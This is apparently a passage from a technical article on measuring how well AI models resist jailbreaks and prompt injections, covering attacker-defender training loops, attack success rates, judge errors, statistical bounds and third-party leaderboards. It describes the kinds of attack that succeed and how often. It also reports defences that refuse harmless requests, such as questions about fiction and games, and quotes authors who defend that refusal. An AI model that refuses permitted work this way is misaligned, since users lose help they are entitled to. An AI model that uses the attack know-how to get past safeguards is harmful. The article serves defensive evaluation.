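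OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 look much better. OpenAI trained this model on attacks from GPT-Red, and *GPT-Red* reports how it did on several tests:

| Test attacks | Who wrote them | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks, and kinds of task, left out of its training | GPT-Red | Resisted between 50% and 89% |
| New attacks in the scenarios of a public competition | GPT-Red, with feedback from the model | ASR below 4% |
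| Text that imitates the model's own reasoning | A related attacker | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Attacks from that competition | People | Resisted all of them |

The researchers made the first test deliberately hard by ranking GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and testing it on the stronger half. They also left out all agentic coding tasks, in which a model works on software with access to files and other tools. GPT-5.6 therefore learned more than how to recognise particular attacks or tasks.

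Most of the test attacks came from GPT-Red or similar attackers, as did the training attacks. The human attacks are independent, but they are a fixed set from a competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran in 2025, when people were attacking older models. People or an unrelated generator would have to write new attacks against GPT-5.6, while seeing its responses, to test whether it is robust in general. GPT-Red was also trained less on jailbreaks than on prompt injections, and a new jailbreak still worked to some extent on GPT-5.6 Sol in the November 2026 test described earlier.

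### More successes, less harm

The attacker's own success rate is a poor guide to whether a loop is working. In CHASE it rose in every round, which looks as if the defender was losing:

| Round | Raw ASR | Average harm score, all attempts | Average harm score, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 76% | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The raw ASR here counts every reply that isn't a refusal as a success. In the first round, those replies were nearly as harmful as the scale allows. By the third round, the defender refused less often, but most of what it wrote was vague or unconvincing. The library's chatbot would behave the same way if it stopped refusing to write newspaper reports but left out the murderer's name. The average harm of an attempt is the ASR multiplied by the average harm of a success, and in CHASE the average harm of a success fell much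 faster than the ASR rose.

A falling ASR can mislead in the opposite direction, if a defence blocks the feeble attacks and lets the few most harmful ones through.

Even the harm score doesn't show whether the attacker or the defender changed. Markasserithodi and colleagues think the stronger defender limited the attacker to weaker successes, but the attacker may also have become less capable. Running the first attacker against the third defender would help separate the two explanations, but they don't report that comparison. The results against the five outside methods are better evidence that the defender improved, because those methods didn't change.

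### The cost to harmless requests

A loop that trains a defence only on attacks teaches it that anything unusual is an attack. Qi and colleagues guarded against this by making 90% of DARWIN-Guard's training examples harmless and disguising half of those with the same strategies as the harmful ones. A disguise alone then doesn't reveal whether a prompt is harmful, so the guardrail has to work out what the prompt is asking for. They tested what happened without these examples on PIQA, a set of everyday practical questions, and on the harmless requests from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful ones:

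| Harmless training examples | PIQA questions allowed | JailbreakBench's harmless requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and disguised | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Plain only | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| None | 58.2% | 25.0% |

When trained without harmless examples, the guardrail blocked two in five ordinary practical questions. Its recall on harmful prompts went up, so a developer who looked only at recall would have chosen the worst of the three versions.

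The CHASE defender similarly fails to answer many safe prompts, though one of its tests didn't show this. Its training included harmless prompts from the public Alpaca collection, and after one round it refused none of 100 other prompts from that collection. But it answered only 44.4% of the 250 safe, dangerous-sounding prompts in XSTest. In a test by Liu and colleagues, the same Llama model answered 92.4% of these prompts before any such training. The CHASE defender did worst on safe questions about games and fiction, answering only 8%.

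Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that the defence's tendency to refuse harmless requests involving fiction is also its strength, because so many jailbreaks are framed as fiction. That may be acceptable for some products, but it would ruin a chatbot for discussing detective novels. They measured these refusals only after the first round. The harm score was lowest after the third, and some of that further improvement may have come from refusing still more harmless requests.

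Liu and colleagues avoided most of this problem by including harmless requests in the training. Half of their seed prompts were harmless, and the attacker also earned a reward if it could disguise one so that the defender refused it. After training, the same Llama model answered 94.9% of XSTest's safe prompts, slightly more than before. It lost some general quality, winning 21.4% of comparisons with GPT-4o on an instruction-following test, down from 24.7%.

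## Tracking robustness across repeated evaluations

Developers who keep retraining a defence want to know whether each version is better than the last. They can record an ASR for each release, but the suite, the judge or the attack budget may change between evaluations as well as the defence.

Suppose the library's supplier reports an ASR of 30% in March, with ten tries per goal, and 16% in September, with five. If the tries are independent and every goal is equally hard, halving the number of tries would explain the whole drop, even if the chatbot had not changed.

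### Conditions for comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under a threat model, which specifies the attackers' goals, what they can do and what counts as success. They set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately measures the probability it is meant to estimate.

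They illustrate coherence with a medical trial. If researchers compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, the new drug could look better even if it did nothing, and a larger trial wouldn't correct the error. The comparison described earlier, which set the best of 392 responses for one attack against a single response for its rival, has the same fault. The rival attack's search produced a suffix at each of its 500 steps. A fairer test would have tried 392 of those suffixes and counted a success if any of them worked.

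A test can be invalid because the requests in it aren't really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities from a study that reported attack success rates above 80% for that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only one prompt clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. On a test like this, a new model that stopped refusing harmless questions about politics would look less safe than the old one.

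Validity can also fail because of the judge. Let $\alpha$ be the true success probability, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The ASR will on average be

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=t\alpha+f(1-\alpha)$$

In an example from the same paper, half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. Yet the measured ASR is 46% for one model and 60% for the other. For the first model, the judge recognises 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes. For the second, it recognises 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of the failed ones.

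Keeping the same judge from one evaluation to the next is therefore not enough, because a new model may write in a way that the judge misreads. This has happened with Claude 2.1, which had a distinctive safe behaviour that two judges often mistook for harmful help, though they rarely made this mistake with other models. One remedy is to have people label a sample of each model's replies, estimate $t$ and $f$ for that model, and solve for the true rate:

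$$\alpha=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]-f}{t-f}$$

In the example, this gives 50% for both models. The correction needs new human labels for every release, and it becomes very noisy if $t$ and $f$ are close together.

### Two defences on two suites

Even with the same judge and budget, a renewed suite can hide most of an improvement. Suppose a developer tests defence 1 on suite 1, and a year later tests defence 2 on suite 2. The table also includes the two combinations that the developer didn't publish:

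| | ASR on suite 1 | ASR on suite 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Defence 2 | 10% | 35% |

The published series is "40%, then 35%", which looks like slight progress. But defence 2 does 30 points better than defence 1 on suite 1, and 25 points better on suite 2. The series hides this because suite 2 is harder. The published change of 5 points is the sum of two much larger ones, from the new defence and the new suite:

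$$35-40=(10-40)+(35-10)=-30+25$$

Each single-suite comparison has its own bias. Suite 1 had been public for a year when defence 2 came out, so the developer may have trained or tuned defence 2 on it, and the gain of 30 points may be too large. The bias of suite 2 depends on how its makers built it. If they kept prompts that had beaten defence 1, some succeeded by luck or exploit quirks of defence 1, so defence 1's 60% is too high and the gain of 25 points is too large. If they developed the prompts against defence 2 instead, defence 2's 35% is too high and the gain is too small.

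The table also gives a rough check for overfitting. From suite 1 to suite 2, defence 2 drops 25 points and defence 1 drops 20, so the excess drop, as defined earlier, is 5 points. With 500 prompts in each suite, the margin of error on that figure could be about 8 points, so the evidence for overfitting is weak.

The conclusion changes if the developer compares proportional reductions instead of percentage points. Defence 2 cuts successful attacks by 75% on suite 1 but by only 42% on suite 2, which looks much more like overfitting. The table doesn't show whether a harder suite should add the same number of points to every defence's ASR or multiply every ASR by the same factor. Publishing all four figures lets readers make both comparisons.

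### What zero successes prove

Sometimes no attack in a suite succeeds. This doesn't prove that the true ASR is zero. If it is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent tries is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If an attack fails in all 500 tries, its success rate is probably below 0.6%, compared with below 3% if it fails in all 100. The remaining risk matters if attackers can keep trying, because a 1% chance per independent try becomes $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%, over 100 tries. A defence with that weakness would still get through a 100-prompt test without a failure 37% of the time.

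Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out which claims a clean result can support. The method compares two hypotheses, that a model's ASR is $p$ or that it is only half as high. A clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the less safe hypothesis by

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

Take 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. If $p$ is 1%, the odds fall to about a fourteenth of what they were. If $p$ is 0.1%, they fall only to 77%, so a clean result hardly changes the picture. The number of prompts needed rises as the harm gets rarer:

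| What a clean result should achieve | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 0.1% | $p$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is the less safe one | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Be less than 5% likely if the ASR is $p$ | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

A single success can also be evidence that a model is the safer one. With 520 prompts and $p$ at 1%, the less safe model would average about five successes and the safer one between two and three, so the safer model is about seven times as likely to produce exactly one. At 0.1%, the less safe model is about 1.5 times as likely to produce exactly one.

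Showing that a defence has improved takes more prompts than showing that its ASR is low. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in ASR from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%. Running both models on the same prompts should help somewhat, if the models tend to fail on the same ones. Even so, a developer whose defence already has an ASR of 1% will struggle to show further improvement on a suite of ordinary size. For the rarest harms, where even 100,000 prompts would reveal little, Kaur recommends using other kinds of evidence instead of building bigger benchmarks.

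All these figures assume independent prompts, but generated prompts come in families. If families have $m$ prompts on average and the results within a family have correlation $\rho$, the suite is worth roughly

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent prompts. Suppose a suite has 500 prompts, 125 from each of four attack methods, with a correlation of 0.1. It is then worth only about 37 independent prompts, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 0.6% to about 8%. Kaur regards this formula as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model for published bounds. The correction for methods also matters mainly if the tester wants to say something about other methods. For fresh prompts from the same four, the smaller bound is closer to right.

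The measured failure rate also depends on whether an evaluation counts prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so the rate per response could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. A later model card that counted responses could therefore report a fivefold improvement without any change in the model.

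Kaur counts an adaptive attack as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the one before. The attack's value as evidence depends on how often it would beat a model with the weakness and how often it would beat an acceptable one. With hypothetical rates of 90% and 10%, one failed attack cuts the odds of weakness ninefold, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts at an ASR of 0.1%. With rates of 90% and 85%, it cuts the odds by only a third.

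Testers who report that an adaptive attack failed should also report how often the same attack succeeds against a model known to be vulnerable. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such reference models but almost never publish this rate. The rate for an acceptable model is harder to estimate, because someone first has to show that the model is acceptable.

### How a reused test leaks information

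The calculations so far assume that the developer built the defence without information from the test. Once the developer changes the defence in response to a score, the next score is for a defence based partly on test results, even if the prompts stay secret.

Scores alone can leak information about a hidden test's answers. In an extreme example, a hidden test has 500 prompts, half of them harmful, and a developer submits 100 guardrails that block texts at random but always treat the same text the same way. They all score close to 50%. The developer reverses every guardrail that scored below 50%, then combines all 100 by majority vote. The combination scores about 64% on the hidden test and 50% on any other prompts.

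*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack of this kind on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. Its remedy is to publish a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise to repeat the old one, so most submissions reveal very little. The system in *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) compares each result on the training data with the result on the hidden data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training result. Otherwise it returns the hidden result with random noise added.

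Reuse has sometimes done less damage in practice than these examples suggest. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues closely followed the original procedures to make new test sets for two image collections that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one collection and by 11 to 14 on the other, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, and the gaps between them were larger on the new tests. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder, and that the drop wasn't due to researchers fitting their models to the old tests.

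We can expect worse from defence testing for several reasons. Attackers change their methods as defences improve, whereas the photographs used to test image classifiers stay the same. A guardrail can also score much higher on a public suite by recognising a template or a dataset's style, as Fomin's probes may have done. A stable ranking is also less reassuring when the proportion of attacks blocked matters. If a defence blocks 95% of the attacks on an old suite and 83% on a new one, it may still be the best available, but the share of attacks that get through has more than tripled.

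The evidence from jailbreak suites is inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues' two suites ranked the models in much the same order, but nobody had yet been able to tune a defence to either suite. The experiment by Chen and colleagues is more relevant. Its gains carried over to hidden benchmarks, but its agents never saw the test prompts, and nobody can ensure that with a public suite.

### Gray Swan's break rates

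Three organisations that test safeguards regularly use different measures. The security startup Gray Swan runs each new model on its own benchmarks and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. For help with chemical and biological weapons, it reports the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt, for 54 models. These are the results for the newest of them, from November 2026:

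| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The success rate for a single attempt is easy to interpret and doesn't depend on how long the tester kept trying, but it is a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed. Over 100 independent attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% could stay the same or rise as high as 76%, depending on how the weakness is spread across the requests. Detecting small differences also takes large samples. If each figure came from 1,000 independent attempts, the gap between 1.4% and 2.3% could easily be due to chance.

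Gray Swan gets new attacks from public competitions. In the one that ended on 27 November 2026, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These competitions test models against people who adapt, but the success rates are hard to compare from month to month because the participants and their methods change. Participants also differ in skill. Gray Swan counts 4,508 of them, of whom 1,179 broke a model at least once.

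### FAR.AI's cost to break a model

The research nonprofit FAR.AI measures how much an attacker would have to spend. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, which combine into more than 100 million attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced tester had put together. The goals covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 goals in a domain. These are the results from July 2026:

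| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be an accident of sampling. The dollar figures themselves depend heavily on the definition. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, gives an average of $24, which is the total spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate what a single attacker would pay to find one and confirm that it works reliably. This attacker screens each candidate on a few goals, then tests the survivors on many more. The expected cost is

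$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\big[K_1+\bar s\,(K_2-K_1)\big]\,\frac{V}{W}\,r$$

where $\bar c$ is the average price of a query, $K_1=8$ the number of queries in the screen, $K_2=103$ the number needed to confirm a jailbreak, and $\bar s$ the share of candidates that pass the screen. Of $V$ candidates, about $W$ would pass both steps. The factor $r$ raises the cost when the successful attacks are mostly variations on one idea, since the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find. If a query costs 2 cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen, one in 50 passes both steps and $r$ is 2, the attacker pays about $35.

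This method gives a cost of $206 for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5. An attacker who skipped the screen would pay $954. The three figures differ fortyfold for the same model and domain, so costs tracked over time are meaningful only if they all use the same definition. The order of the models didn't change when Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions.

A cost in dollars can also change when the defence doesn't. If a developer halved the price of its model, $\bar c$ and the cost of breaking the model would halve too. Testers who want to follow a defence over several years should therefore publish the number of queries next to the price.

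When no attack succeeds, $W$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues then set $W$ to 3, using the same reasoning as the $3/n$ bound. The resulting $14,200 mostly reflects how many attacks they tried. It is the same for all 12 combinations of model and domain in which they found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5. Zero successes among 1,000 random attacks means that fewer than about 0.3% of the 100 million possible attack combinations are universal jailbreaks, which still allows for nearly 300,000 of them. None of the 500 expert attacks succeeded either, which makes such a large number less plausible. Neither result covers attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which the study left out because of their cost.

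When people checked the judge's verdicts, they found that it had missed 33% of the successful biology jailbreaks, compared with 11% of the successful cyber ones. If it made those errors evenly, an attack that worked on every biology goal would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. This may partly explain why Timm and colleagues found no universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same test found ten on the older Grok 4.3.

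The comparison between the two versions of Grok shows the benefit of a fixed set of attacks. Grok 4.5 eliminated those ten biology jailbreaks but had at least as many universal jailbreaks as its predecessor in each of the other four domains. A single overall score would have hidden the improvement. The test is already too easy to measure progress in Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences, since neither their newer models nor the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had any universal jailbreaks.

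FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gray Swan's 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol measure different things. Gray Swan counts any single success, while FAR.AI requires one attack to work on most goals in a domain. A model can fail on 2.3% of attempts and still have no universal jailbreak, so the two results aren't evidence that the newer model got worse.

### The UK AI Security Institute's expert hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute has experts attack a model and records how long they take. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) says the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The experts still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

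Expert time is easy to understand and, unlike a frozen suite, reflects adaptation. However, the fortyfold increase covers only one kind of misuse and two models. Davies contrasts about 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and reports that the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. A developer could therefore make great progress on the requests it cares most about and very little on the rest.

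Hours are also an unreliable measure for comparisons over several years. Experts learn from each model they break and their tools improve, so a model that takes 7 hours to break in 2027 would probably be more robust than one that took 7 hours in 2025. A new attack generator could also cut the time from hours to minutes even if the defence stayed the same. And in Kaur's terms, an expert's search is one trial however long it lasts. To tell whether a new model takes longer to break, evaluators should have several experts separately attack both that model and an older one as a control.

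### A reporting scheme

No single number can track robustness, but four measurements together cover most of the problems. For each release, the developer would run all four on the old defence as well as the new one. Here is what a report on the two invented defences might look like:

| Measurement | Defence 1 | Defence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on an anchor set (suite 1), one try per prompt | 40% | 10% |
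| ASR on a fresh private set (suite 2), one try per prompt | 60% | 35% |
| ASR of an adaptive attack, up to 60 queries per goal | 95% | 85% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 4% | 12% |

The anchor set is a suite that testers reuse unchanged from one release to the next. It gives the longest series of comparable scores and can show that old weaknesses have returned. It is also the part that developers are most likely to overfit to, especially once its prompts are public. Testers should expect to run a replacement alongside it for at least one release and then retire it.

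The fresh private set is a renewed suite that the developer hasn't seen. Its makers should either leave both defences out of the development models or use them equally, and they should limit how often they report scores on it. Running both defences on each new set produces a chain of comparisons, with version 1 against version 2 on one set and version 2 against version 3 on the next. This works even if each set lasts for only one release, although the errors add up along the chain.

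The adaptive attack should use the same generator, information and number of queries for every defence. In the invented report, most of the apparent progress disappears under this attack, since a persistent attacker still succeeds on 85% of goals. However, a fixed generator will become outdated as real attackers get better ones. Testers could run last year's generator and this year's on both defences, much as saved attackers were run against saved defenders in the work on DARWIN-Guard and GPT-Red. If the ASR rises with the new generator but not the old one, the attacks improved and the defence didn't get worse.

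The rate of wrongly refused harmless requests shows how much the defence inconveniences its users. Defence 2 wrongly refuses three times as many as defence 1, so some of its gain may come from refusing more requests of every kind. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. A combined score is convenient for choosing a model, but reports that track a defence should also show the two rates separately, because the combined score can stay level while the model blocks more attacks and refuses more harmless requests.

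The report should give the number of successes and tries behind each percentage, so that readers can work out the margin of error. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about frontier models and found only one harm rate with both numbers stated exactly. The report should also say what counts as a try, how well the judge performed on a human-labelled sample from each defence, and which attacks or strategies are new.

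The old defence is the hardest part to keep, because outside testers can't run a new suite on a model once the company has retired it. Testers can at least keep every prompt, reply and verdict. If they later change the judge, they can run the new one on the old replies and see how much of the difference in ASR comes from the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers often can't repair a bad comparison afterwards unless they recorded their results in this much detail.
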